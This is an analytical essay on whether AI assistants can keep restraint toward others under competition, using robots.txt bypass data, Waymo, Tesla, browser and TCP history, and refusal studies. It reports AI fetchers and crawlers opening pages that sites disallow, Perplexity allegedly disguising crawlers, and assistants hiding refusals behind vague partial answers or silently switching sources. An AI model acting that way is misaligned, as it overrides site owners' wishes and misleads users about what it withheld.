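TollBit regularly publishes figures on how often AI bots ignore robots.txt. It has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells publishers a paywall that charges bots for access, and reports of bots ignoring the file help sell it. Search Engine Journal points out that TollBit also counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the bot operator's own rules are. For example, it counts a visit by ChatGPT-User to a page that robots.txt disallows for that bot, even though OpenAI now says the file may not apply to such visits.

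| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 3.3% | Share of all AI bot requests that went against robots.txt |
| April–June 2025 | 13.26% | The same |
| October–December 2025 | 30% (42% for ChatGPT-User) | The same, reported as a share of scrapes |
| January–June 2026 | About 15% | AI page fetchers on European sites that reached disallowed pages |

The first three rows show a ninefold rise in a year. TollBit's *State of the Bots* for the first quarter of 2025 reports over 26 million AI scrapes that bypassed the file in March alone. The last row covers only one type of program in one region and leaves out the training and search crawlers that the earlier rows include, so it does not show that bypassing then fell by half.

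The share of AI requests that violate robots.txt can rise because the mix of programs changes, so a ninefold rise doesn't necessarily mean that AI programs became nine times less obedient. Suppose training crawlers always obey the file, page fetchers always ignore it, and 40% of fetchers' requests are for disallowed pages. If fetchers go from making a quarter of all AI requests to making three-quarters, the share that violates the file rises from 10% to 30%, even though no program has changed its behaviour.

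Traffic did shift in that direction. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for over 20% of web domains, found that crawling in response to users' actions grew more than 15-fold in 2025. Digiday reports that between the second and fourth quarters of that year, training crawls on TollBit's sites fell by around 15% while real-time fetching rose by around 33%. A second possible cause is that more owners wrote disallow lines, which gives programs more rules to break. TollBit called the growth in such lines modest in mid-2025, so this probably explains less of the rise.

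Press accounts also disagree about what the 30% figure measures. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that AI programs ignore the file around 30% of the time, while Digiday reports that 30% of all AI scrapes went against it. Suppose a program requests 100 pages and 30 of them are disallowed. It ignored the rules 10% of the time if it also avoided 270 other disallowed pages, but 100% of the time if it avoided none. A server's log records only the visits that happen, so it is hard to tell from the log how many pages a program avoided.

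OpenAI's rule change probably doesn't explain all of ChatGPT-User's 42% bypass rate. The new wording appeared on 9 December, with 23 of the quarter's 92 days left. With steady traffic, the rate would have been only about 25% even if every fetch after that date, and none before it, had bypassed robots.txt. Unless traffic jumped in December, many of the bypasses happened while OpenAI's documentation still listed ChatGPT-User among the programs that followed robots.txt.

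A test from a few months earlier suggests the opposite. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, an August 2025 post on Cloudflare's blog, Corral, Singhal and colleagues accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers when a website blocked them. They also tested ChatGPT and found that ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped when the file disallowed it. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots and had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI. The findings may differ because ChatGPT-User behaved differently on different sites, or because it changed between August and the end of the year.

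### Refusing an agent and being ignored by it

Coverage of TollBit's report on the first half of 2026 includes two kinds of percentage that are easy to confuse. The first is the share of sites that disallow a given program. Search Engine Journal reports that 26% of North American sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 9% of European ones. For Perplexity-User, the shares are 26% and 13%. These figures reflect what site owners wrote in their files, not how often either program broke a rule.

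The second is the share of those sites where the program opened disallowed pages. ChatGPT-User, Youbot and Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named them. If 9 of 100 European sites disallow Claude-User, a comparable figure for Claude-User would be a share of those 9. A site also seems to count towards the "nearly half" whether the program opened one forbidden page or thousands, so the figure can't be compared with the 42% of requests.

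A program that few sites name in robots.txt has few rules to break, so PPC Land warns that a low count of bypasses may show only that the program is obscure. This applies to the evidence on Anthropic, which is favourable but thin. TollBit's list of companies whose crawlers bypassed robots.txt in mid-2025 included ByteDance, OpenAI, Meta, Perplexity and Amazon, but not Anthropic. In a separate test, TollBit prompted Claude more than 200 times to read a page TollBit had built, and saw Claude-User check robots.txt before opening the page. But the test site's file did not block any program, so the test showed that Claude-User reads the file, not that it obeys it.

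TollBit's sample also makes its regional comparisons hard to generalize. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* lists 456 European publishers in the sample of 3,906. On the median European site, AI programs ignored the file nearly three times as often as on the median North American one. Cloudflare and the security firm DataDome did not find the same regional gap in the amount of scraping. Grzegorz Piechota, a researcher at the news-media association INMA, suggested that TollBit's mix of customers might explain part of the difference.

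### What Claude's users give up

The disallow figures give a rough idea of how much Anthropic's rule limits Claude's users. If about a quarter of North American publishers disallow Claude-User, Claude can't fetch live pages from those sites when a user asks. The true share for the whole web is probably lower, since TollBit's customers are publishers who care about controlling bots. But a count of sites treats a village newsletter the same as a national newspaper, which users ask about far more often.

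The loss also depends on the question. Many sites report yesterday's election result, so Claude can answer from one that allows it access. But if a user wants a summary of a particular article and its publisher disallows Claude-User, Claude can't provide one, while an assistant that ignores robots.txt could.

OpenAI would give up more than Anthropic does by adopting Anthropic's rule, because more sites disallow ChatGPT-User than any other fetcher. Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because if Claude became as popular as ChatGPT, more publishers would probably disallow Claude-User, and the same promise would keep Claude's users from more pages.

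The newspaper doesn't always gain when Claude stays away. The restraint works if the user opens the article herself, because the newspaper gets the visit. If she asks ChatGPT instead, it opens the page and the newspaper gains nothing. This is complete leakage, as when unrestrained diners take the tables in the lottery. If Claude answers from another site, the newspaper avoids the cost of serving a bot but may still lose its reader.

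Whether users notice depends on what the assistant tells them. If Claude explains that the publisher does not allow it access, users know what they are missing and can decide whether to visit the page themselves. Few users will know that a better source existed if the assistant uses another one without saying so. A developer worried about losing customers has a reason to prefer that the assistant say nothing, which is less honest and sends the newspaper fewer readers.

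TollBit's and Cloudflare's figures come from server logs, which count visits to websites, so they cannot show whether Anthropic has lost customers over the rule. Comparing the growth of Claude and ChatGPT would not show it either, because the two products differ in price, quality and much else. Anthropic could find out from its own records. When a large site adds a disallow line for Claude-User, people who often ask Claude about that site lose access to it through Claude, on a date they did not choose. If they then use Claude less than similar users who never asked about the site, the rule is the likely cause. Browsing records from a panel of volunteers could show whether people took the same questions to a rival.

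The developer sets any limit on restaurant bookings or job applications itself, so it could test the effect with an experiment. It could let a random half of new users send 12 applications a month and the other half 50, then count how many in each group were still using the assistant six months later. It should also count how many got interviews, because users with the lower limit might leave more often even if they did just as well.

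## What happened to restraint in cars, browsers and internet software?

AI assistants are too new to show whether restraint lasts under competition, but older products have faced the same pressure. Waymo's driverless taxis used to give way to almost everyone. Most web browsers once opened only two connections to a website at a time, and for decades the software that shares out internet capacity has sent data more slowly when a line is full. In these cases, as with assistants, a developer decided how considerate the product would be, and that decision affected other people.

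### Waymo's polite taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other American cities. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that if a Waymo and another car reached a stop sign together, the Waymo used to wait. By late 2025 the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, called this "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco".

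One passenger's account shows how Waymo's earlier, more cautious driving could lose it business. Jennifer Jeffries had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, but she avoided them for trips downtown because one had left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now takes Waymos downtown and finds that they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver. The earlier driving had made her trips worse, she had noticed, and she had other ways to travel. Her account describes a choice she actually made, which a survey answer about self-driving cars would not, but she is a single rider, and Bindley's article gives no figures on how many passengers Waymo had been losing.

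Ludwick's second reason was that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Suppose that going second at a four-way stop delays a car by four seconds. When a Waymo gives way to a lone car, the Waymo's passenger loses four seconds and the other driver gains four. If three cars are queuing behind the Waymo, their drivers lose four seconds each as well, so giving way adds 16 seconds of delay and saves four. Waymo's cars will also now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, which helps everyone stuck behind them. Some of the old caution therefore burdened other people too, and dropping it was not a defection.

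Other changes do seem to disadvantage pedestrians and other drivers. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it. At another junction, a Waymo avoided waiting its turn by setting off alongside the car next to it. Police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. Bindley said in an interview for NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that the company had deliberately made its cars more assertive but had not set out to make them bend the rules.

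Waymo's safety record is good, but it doesn't show who bore the burden of the company's shift to more assertive driving. *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (Streetsblog USA, July 2026) reported on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymos had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers across four cities. In San Francisco the figure was only 35%, possibly because the cities differ in which crashes count as reportable to police. The study compared Waymos with human drivers, so it didn't measure the effect of the more assertive style. That would require comparing assertive and deferential Waymos on the same streets, and even then the comparison would miss pedestrians who jumped back unhurt.

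Regulators have since restricted the cars for a different reason. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states too, its second such pause since the rides began in 2025, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The department wants proof that the cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has not blamed the assertive driving style.

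The law has also changed since Bindley wrote, when Californian police could not cite a car that had no driver. Rules that the state adopted in April 2026 let them cite the company, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo would then face some consequence for an illegal U-turn, but it still faces none for a lawful one that makes other drivers brake.

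### Tesla's Mad Max profile

Waymo described its change as a way to fit in with traffic, while Tesla promoted a setting for getting through traffic faster. Tesla's Full Self-Driving system steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises. In October 2025, Tesla reposted a social media message that described the system's new "Mad Max" mode as weaving "through traffic at an incredible pace" and recommended it to anyone running late (Shepardson, 2025, *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*).

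The benefit to the driver may be small. Driving ten miles at 75 miles an hour instead of 65 saves about 1.2 minutes. Each lane change can make someone else brake, which delays that person by a second or two and adds a little risk. So weaving within the speed limit is a fair example of how an unrestrained assistant might behave, though speeding isn't, because it breaks the law.

After social media reports that cars in this mode could break speed limits, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Tesla for information. The agency added that the driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. This favours Tesla, which can sell a faster driving mode while drivers are liable for speeding. Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, citing 58 reports of traffic violations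 that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those figures cover the whole system, so they are not evidence about Mad Max in particular.

The Mad Max inquiry seems to have no reported outcome. The agency is now considering a similar complaint about Tesla's robotaxis, which have no supervising driver to blame. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition alleging that these cars exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA opened the file on 9 October 2026, estimated the fleet at 1,000 vehicles, and listed four incidents, none with a crash or an injury. It has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to start a formal investigation, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*.

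### Browsers and the two-connection limit

Browser makers faced a similar choice much earlier. To load a web page, a browser opens one or more connections to the site's server and fetches the page's text, pictures and code over them. Under older versions of HTTP, the web's basic standard, each connection normally handles one file at a time. If a page has 30 pictures that each take a tenth of a second to fetch, loading them all takes 1.5 seconds over two connections and half a second over six, as long as the line has spare capacity.

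Fielding's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*, the HTTP standard in 1999, advised browsers to keep no more than two connections open to any one server. The stated aims were to improve response times and avoid congestion. The limit was worded as "SHOULD NOT", which in such documents is a strong recommendation, and browser makers could exceed it without breaking any law.

The limit mattered because a busy line divides its capacity roughly equally among connections, even if several belong to the same household. If ten households share a line that carries 20 megabits per second and each browser opens two connections, every household gets 2 megabits per second. If one browser opens six connections, its household gets 5 and the others get about 1.7 each. Once every browser opens six, each household is back at 2, as in the restaurant lottery. Woolley (2006) made this argument on a web standards mailing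 list, calling the limit a matter of "good neighbourliness" and pointing out that extra connections would bring no significant benefit if everyone followed the same convention.

Not everyone did. In *Number of persistent connections per HTTP server?*, Dawkins (2002) reported that two browsers already opened four connections to proxies, the machines through which an office or internet provider may route its traffic. The larger change came around 2008. The table draws on the list in Souders (2008), *Roundup on Parallel Connections*.

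| Browser | Connections per server before | Connections per server after |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | 2 (version 7) | 6 (version 8) |
| Firefox | 2 (version 2) | 6 (version 3) |
| Opera | 4 (version 9.63) | 8 (version 10.51) |

Steve Souders, a web performance specialist, welcomed the change in Internet Explorer because pages would load faster, and he hoped Firefox would follow. He accepted that it put the burden on website operators, who would have to check that their servers could cope. Browser makers therefore got the credit for faster pages that depended partly on other people's work.

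But many website operators wanted more connections. Mark Nottingham, an engineer at Yahoo, raised the question with the group revising the standard and listed the ways sites were already evading the limit (Nottingham, 2008). Some spread their files over several servers so that browsers would treat each one separately. Others replied in an older version of HTTP because some browsers then opened four connections. This made the limit hard to defend, since it was meant to protect the sites that were evading it.

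Engineers also disagreed about how much harm the extra connections still did. Dave Morris, in a message that Microsoft's Josh Cohen quoted, argued that the limit dated from a time when a home user was lucky to have a 128-kilobit connection. Replying to a later proposal, Gettys (2009) said tests had shown that a single connection was fastest and that extra ones mainly made up for badly written software. He thought they might do less harm to others than in 1999, but he had seen no data. In a 2011 comment under Souders' article, Nottingham warned that a browser that opened eight connections to each of ten addresses, and sent the usual three packets on each, would put 240 packets on the line at once. That is about a third of a megabyte, enough to disrupt other programs.

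Browser makers kept some restraint where abandoning it would have hurt their own users. Internet Explorer 8 went back to two connections on dial-up lines and behind proxies. Souders explained that a server receiving too many requests from one proxy might mistake them for an attack and block the proxy's address, cutting off everyone behind it.

The HTTP standard eventually changed to match what browsers were doing. In *HTTP/1.1 Message Syntax and Routing*, Fielding and Reschke (2014) dropped the specific limit on connections, which they said had proved "impractical for many applications". They still asked browsers to be conservative and warned that servers might reject an excessive number of connections. Browsers typically open no more than six under HTTP/1.1, according to http.dev's *HTTP Connection Management*. The newer HTTP/2 carries many requests over a single connection, which removes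 much of the reason for opening more.

Internet Explorer, the most widely used browser of the time, kept to two connections for years while Safari and Opera offered four. That suggests a restrained product can keep its users for a while. But Internet Explorer came with Windows, so many people never chose it.

### How TCP shares a line

Browser connections run on TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, which splits data into packets, sends them, checks that they arrive and sets the sending speed. If packets reach a router faster than it can pass them on, they wait in a queue, and when the queue is full the router discards new arrivals.

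The classic slow-down rule, which the computer scientist Van Jacobson published in 1988, treats a missing packet as a sign that the line is full. It has four steps:

1. The sender limits how many packets can be on their way at once. This limit is the congestion window.
2. The window starts small and doubles with each round trip, the time a packet takes to arrive and its receipt takes to come back.
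3. Once the window reaches a threshold, which the sender sets from earlier losses, it grows by only one packet per round trip.
4. When a packet goes missing, the sender halves the window and returns to step 3.

This rule also makes connections share fairly. Suppose a line has room for 100 packets per round trip, and Ana's download has a window of 80 while Ben's has 20. The line overflows, both lose a packet, and their windows halve to 40 and 10. Each then grows by one packet per round trip, so after 25 round trips the line is full again, with windows of 65 and 35. The gap has shrunk from 60 packets to 30, and it halves again at every overflow.

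If Ben's software ignored lost packets, Ana's would keep halving its window while his kept growing, until he had nearly the whole line. If everyone's software ignored them, the line would fill with packets that routers discard and senders resend. The internet came close to this in 1986, before Jacobson's rule. He reported that the speed between two sites 400 yards apart in Berkeley had fallen from 32,000 bits per second to 40.

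No law required the rule, yet most systems kept it for decades. One reason is that TCP is part of the operating system, so a handful of companies and the volunteers who maintain Linux decided whether most of the world's computers would follow it. Another is that users don't see the setting, since ordinary programs use the operating system's TCP software, and few people consider congestion control when they choose a computer.

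Shared standards also helped. In 1989 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, made the rule mandatory for TCP software. By contrast, it only recommended the two-connection limit. Nobody inspected computers for compliance, and a written standard alone doesn't ensure it, as browsers' Do Not Track setting later showed. But the TCP standard gave engineers at rival companies a common default.

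The rule is also partly in the sender's own interest. Software that ignores a full line loses its own packets and has to resend them, and it slows down everything else its user is doing on that line.

Under the original rule, a sender with a window of 10,000 packets halves it after one loss and needs 5,000 round trips to recover, which takes more than eight minutes if each lasts a tenth of a second. CUBIC, which became the default in Linux in 2006, softened the rule. It cuts the window to 70% instead of 50% and recovers much faster, but it still slows down when packets go missing.

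### Google's BBR and the older CUBIC

In 2016 Google introduced BBR, which estimates how fast the slowest link on the route can deliver data and how long an uncongested round trip takes. It then sends at about the rate that keeps that link full without a long queue. If the link delivers 1,000 packets a second and a round trip takes 0.05 seconds, about 50 packets fill it. CUBIC keeps adding packets beyond that until the queue overflows.

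There is a good engineering case for not slowing down every time packets are lost. A weak wireless signal can lose packets even when the line is almost empty, and CUBIC then slows down unnecessarily. In simulations for *BBR Fairness Evaluation Using NS-3* (2024), BBR and CUBIC both used over 90% of a loss-free line, but BBR produced a much shorter queue and faster round trips. BBR also kept its speed when about 1% of packets were lost.

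The first version of BBR can take far more than an equal share of a line it shares with CUBIC, because CUBIC slows down after a loss and BBR does not. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control*, set out to explain measurements in which one BBR connection took about 40% of a line's capacity against as many as 16 connections using CUBIC or the classic rule. With 16 competing connections, an equal share would have been about 6%, but those 16 averaged under 4% each.

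Their explanation is that BBR caps how much of its data can be in transit. On a shared line, BBR takes capacity from competing connections until it reaches the cap. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025) summarises the model as saying that the cap does not depend on the number of competing connections. A lone BBR connection therefore takes about as much capacity from 16 competing connections as from two.

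Google could make this change without anyone's agreement because the sender sets the speed, and when someone watches a YouTube video, the sender is Google's server. Running CUBIC on the viewer's laptop doesn't affect the download. *BBR's Sharing Behavior* cites recent estimates that BBR now carries about 40% of internet traffic by volume.

Researchers outside Google tested BBR and published the problems they found. *Model-Based Insights on the Performance, Fairness, and Stability of BBR* (2022) confirmed, with a mathematical model and experiments, that BBR's first version can share a line unfairly, especially with algorithms that respond to packet loss. The second version also responds to packet loss and is mostly fair to those algorithms, according to *BBR's Sharing Behavior*. Google thus restored part of the restraint without a legal order.

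Later versions of BBR still don't follow the classic rule exactly. Under that rule, a sender's speed falls with the square root of the loss rate, so quadrupling the loss rate halves the speed. Some newer routers use this relationship to balance two kinds of traffic. *When Coupling Backfires* (2026) finds that BBR upsets the balance because it does not follow the rule.

BBR may not take over completely, though. In *Are We Heading Towards a BBR-Dominant Internet?*, Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022) modelled connections switching to BBR and found that its speed advantage over CUBIC shrinks as more of them do. Suppose, for simplicity, that ten connections share a line, and those using BBR always take 40% of it between them, however many there are. A single BBR connection would get 40%, and the other nine about 7% each. With four BBR connections, all ten would get 10%. If a fifth switched, each BBR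 connection would get only 8%, so it would have been faster staying with CUBIC.

| Connections using BBR | Share of each BBR connection | Share of each CUBIC connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 6.7% | 15% |

With four BBR connections, nobody gains by switching. A CUBIC user who moved to BBR would see their share fall from 10% to 8%, and a BBR user who went back to CUBIC would fall to 8.6%. In reality BBR's total share rises as it spreads, so the balance point differs from line to line. Mishra and colleagues similarly conclude that the internet should settle into a stable mix of BBR and CUBIC if operators care mainly about speed. Operators who choose BBR for its shorter delays might still switch beyond that point.

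### Why TCP's restraint outlasted the browser limit

The number of developers can't be the whole explanation. Only a few organisations made the main browsers, just as a few made the main operating systems, and both groups worked with the IETF. Yet Internet Explorer and Firefox tripled their connection limits at about the same time.

A more important difference is that TCP's rule slows a download only when the line is full, so restraint has almost no effect on speed when the line is empty. The two-connection limit applied on every line, busy or idle, and became more of a nuisance as lines got faster. Waymo's old, polite driving style had a similar flaw, since a car that always waits will also wait when waiting helps nobody.

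Users could also notice when the browser limit slowed pages. Reviewers could measure page speed, and browser makers could advertise it. Jeffries noticed her stationary taxi, and Tesla's Mad Max mode was attractive only because drivers expected to feel the difference. By contrast, users did not see TCP's restraint. The company that found a reason to change it was a sender that controlled its own servers and cared about small gains in video delivery.

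However, restraint can give way even when it is invisible. OpenAI and Google, for example, exempted their page fetchers from robots.txt. A sender that ignores a congested line loses some of its own packets, but a fetcher that ignores robots.txt burdens the publisher instead.

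## Will people choose a product that holds back for others' sake?

Few people knew that TCP was slowing their downloads for strangers' benefit, so few had a reason to object. If a developer tells users that its assistant holds back for others' sake, they can accept that or switch to another product. Research on similar choices suggests that people are more likely to approve of restrained products than to choose them.

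### Cars that would sacrifice a passenger

The clearest evidence of this gap concerns self-driving cars. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans, run in 2015 with 182 to 451 participants each. The surveys asked about a car that must either run over several pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger. In the first, 76% of the 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the passenger's death would save only one pedestrian, 23% approved.

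Three of the later surveys also asked participants to judge these cars as buyers. In the third and sixth, they rated how likely they would be to buy a car on a scale up to 100. In the fourth, they divided 100 points among several kinds of programming. The table gives the median answers.

| Survey | Participants | Car that may sacrifice its passengers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 259 | 19, as a car to buy | 50, for a car that always protects its passengers |
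| Fourth | 267 | 33, as a car to buy | 50, as a car for other people |
| Sixth | 393 | 21, if the government requires this programming | 59, if it does not |

The third survey asked participants to imagine that a family member was in the car with them. They still leaned towards calling the sacrifice moral, but they did not want to own a car that would make it.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, and it has the same structure as Ana and Ben's choice. Suppose an accident will kill either one passenger or ten pedestrians, and a resident of the town is equally likely to be any of the eleven. Her chance of dying is 10 in 11 if the car protects its passenger and 1 in 11 if it protects the pedestrians, so she should want every car in town to protect the pedestrians. But her own car's programming affects her only when she is riding in it, and then she is safer if it protects her,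 while a car that protects pedestrians would help only strangers.

These ratings are weak evidence about sales. A score of 21 against 59 doesn't mean that about a third as many people would buy the car. Participants earned 25 cents each for answering, spent no money, and came from an online labour market that doesn't necessarily represent the American public. Even the car that always protected its passengers scored only 50 in the third survey. In the sixth survey, some participants may have disliked the government's involvement more than the programming. The third survey avoids that problem and still shows a large gap.

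The stakes also make the result hard to apply to assistants. Someone who won't risk a child's life for ten strangers might willingly arrive four minutes late for their sake. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that they had measured opinion at the very beginning of a new public issue, and that it might change.

### Detours that help other drivers

Some research on road traffic records what people do when asked to make smaller sacrifices. In a five-week experiment in early 2017, an app messaged 28 commuters in the Dutch city of Enschede 15 minutes before they usually left for work. On two working days a week, it recommended a detour that would ease congestion but typically add two to seven minutes to the drive. On the other days, it recommended the usual route.

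The share of people who accepted the detour fell as the choice became more real. In a separate online survey, 211 people imagined a 28-minute commute and a detour that took three or seven minutes longer. When the message resembled those in the field experiment, they chose the detour 57% of the time. At least a month before the experiment, 41% of the commuters who answered a question about their own journey said they would take the detour. Once the messages began, the commuters took it 31% of the time when the app recommended it.

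So few people took part that the drop from 41% to 31% could be due to chance, but the drop from 57% to 31% is too large for that. Commuters who had said they would take the detour took it 56% of the time, compared with 17% for those who had said they wouldn't. The 31% may include detours that had nothing to do with the message, because drivers went another way 12% of the time even when the app recommended the usual route.

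After each trip, the app asked drivers why they had chosen their route. Most drivers who took the detour said they wanted to improve traffic. Some of those who refused said they saw no heavy traffic on their usual road, expected the detour to be congested, or thought one car would make no difference. Three of the 13 who explained a refusal said the detour took too much time. Nobody said they didn't want to help, although drivers may have been reluctant to tell the researchers that.

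Drivers are generally less willing to take longer detours. Vosough and Roncoli (2024) cite eight publications in which fewer drivers followed advice to take a detour as the time they had to give up increased. *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum*, a survey using routes in a real road network, found the same pattern and estimated how much time a given share of drivers would sacrifice for a given benefit to others. It also suggests that the way an app presents the recommendation could affect whether drivers follow it. The Enschede experiment detected no effect of the detour's length, but it had only 28 participants, too few to rule one out.

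A much larger Dutch trial had a more encouraging result. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial with in-car travel* describes a service that spread its users across different roads. Its approximately 20,000 active participants followed 50% of the route advice they received during a trip, which the evaluators considered high. But this kind of service tries to shorten the driver's own trip as well as other people's, so some drivers who followed the advice probably gave up nothing. The 50% is therefore not directly comparable with the 31% in Enschede.

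When fewer people agree to hold back, the benefit shrinks, and so does the disadvantage to those who do. In the earlier example of two roads into town, a developer moved 10% of all drivers to the slow road, which cut the fast road's time from 60 minutes to 54. If only 31% of those drivers had agreed to move, the fast road would have taken about 58 minutes. The average trip would have been shortened by 1.8 minutes instead of 5.4, and the drivers who agreed would have arrived about two minutes after those who refused.

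These experiments measured whether drivers followed advice, and a driver who ignores advice can keep using the app. So the 69% refusal rate in Enschede doesn't mean that 69% of users would leave a restrained navigation assistant. But users can't ignore the restraint as easily when the assistant acts for them. If a booking assistant sends one request where a rival would send fifty, a user who dislikes the rule has to use another assistant or make the other requests herself.

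### Paying more to spare someone else

Shoppers face the same question when a cheaper product harms someone else. Suppose a firm can make a lamp for 10 francs with a method that pollutes a neighbour's well, or for 12 francs with one that doesn't. If buyers look only at the price, a firm that uses the cleaner method must either absorb the extra 2 francs or lose customers.

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a laboratory market in Switzerland where low-cost production harmed third parties and a more expensive method reduced the harm. Many firms and consumers consistently preferred to avoid the harm. Some of the products traded were the more responsible kind, and buyers paid more for them. This behaviour generally persisted when the researchers changed how the market worked.

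Laboratory choices like these seem somewhat related to everyday shopping. *Fairness in Markets and Market Experiments* (Engelmann, Friedrichsen and Kübler, 2018) describes an experimental market in which buyers could pay more so that a worker earned a higher wage. Buyers who did so were also more likely to choose a fair-trade product before the experiment and to be willing to pay extra for fair trade at the end of it. But the same people made all these choices within one study, so the link could partly reflect a wish to appear consistent.

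Both markets show that a restrained product can get by with only the buyers who care, if there are enough of them to keep its maker in business. For a developer of AI assistants, this is the most hopeful result in the research on consumer choice, but the market for AI assistants differs in two ways that make the result hard to rely on.

In Bartling and colleagues' market, a buyer could reduce the harm to somebody on her own each time she chose a responsible product over a harmful one. In the earlier ticket example, by contrast, 100,000 fans' assistants send five million requests, so a fan who switches to an assistant that sends one request instead of fifty reduces the load by only about 0.001%. She might gladly pay 2 francs to keep a neighbour's well clean and still see no point in giving up her place in the queue. Some of the Enschede drivers gave a similar reason for refusing the detour.

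The other difference is what the buyer gives up. A fair-trade shopper gives up money and can see how much on the price tag, while a user of a restrained booking assistant gives up some chance of getting a table and rarely knows how much. The assistant may even cost the same each month as its rivals, so comparing prices would not reveal this disadvantage.

A developer might also attract customers who admire the company, for example because it has taken a political stand they agree with. They would be rewarding the company's stance rather than its assistant's conduct, and might still leave if the assistant failed to get them concert tickets.

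### How users react to refusals

Research on AI assistants themselves has focused on refusals. Most of the requests in these studies could cause harm directly, such as those for hateful jokes or dangerous instructions, so refusing them is not an example of collective restraint. But the studies show what people do when an assistant visibly holds back, as Claude does when it won't open a newspaper's page.

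Votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that voters strongly dislike refusals. Each voter types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Because of ties, an ordinary answer wins less than half the time. Stefan Pasch (2025) analysed about 50,000 of these votes. According to Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, Pasch found that refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with a usual 36%.

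This comparison puts refusals at a disadvantage because the voter sees a refusal beside an answer that probably complied. Someone who uses one assistant at home sees only the refusal. Kireyev also points out that Pasch's figures don't adjust for differences between the questions that models refuse and those they answer.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested whether the style of a refusal matters. They gave 480 people in the United States eight requests each to put to a chatbot, half with a harmless motive to imagine and half with a malicious one. For instance, a participant asked for classic jokes either as a humorist compiling a book or as someone who wanted to offend people. The researchers had prepared five kinds of response, and participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to keep using the chatbot.

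| Response | What the chatbot did | Estimated willingness to use it again |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Gave the specific information | 5.5 |
| Partial answer | Talked about the subject in general terms, without admitting that it was leaving anything out | 4.3 |
| Refusal with reasons | Declined and explained why | 3.3 |
| Redirection | Declined and offered related information | 3.2 |
| Flat refusal | Declined in a sentence | 2.5 |

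A flat refusal lowered scores by three points, and adding an explanation recovered less than one of them. The partial answer did much better, but it worked by hiding the refusal. Zheng and colleagues designed it to look cooperative while being deliberately vague. Participants rated it about as transparent as the explained refusal, although they could see only the response in front of them, not what the chatbot had withheld.

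Participants' ratings depended most on whether the response matched what they thought the chatbot should share, and their motives made little difference. That could help a developer whose assistant holds back, since users who expect it to respect publishers' wishes may be less annoyed when it does. But participants rated the match and their satisfaction at the same time, so people who disliked a response for any reason may have marked it down on both. They were also playing roles, and the chatbot's refusal to tell a joke had no real consequences for them.

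### What refused users did next

Kireyev measured what people did after a refusal, using records of real conversations with 15 AI models. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies, so simply comparing refused users with other users would overstate the effect of refusals. For a model called Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than others, but the gap shrank to about 3 points after Kireyev adjusted for the content and riskiness of their requests.

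Kireyev's method, which he calls RAW (for "refusal aversion in the wild"), relies on the fact that AI models choose their words partly by chance, so a model may refuse a request from one person and grant the same request to another. In the records for one version of GPT-4, the same request for a story based on the film *Encanto* appears word for word in ten conversations. The model refused nine times and complied once. Kireyev compared many such near-identical requests and checked whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply.

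Thirteen combinations of model and conversation set had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, Kireyev found no clear effect. The largest fall, 17.4 points, was for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The fall was 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version.

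A fall of 13.4 points is large because many people send only one message anyway. Kireyev's figures imply that, for requests like the ones that version refused, about 27.5% of users would have written again after an answer, while 14.1% did after a refusal. The refusal therefore roughly halved the number who continued.

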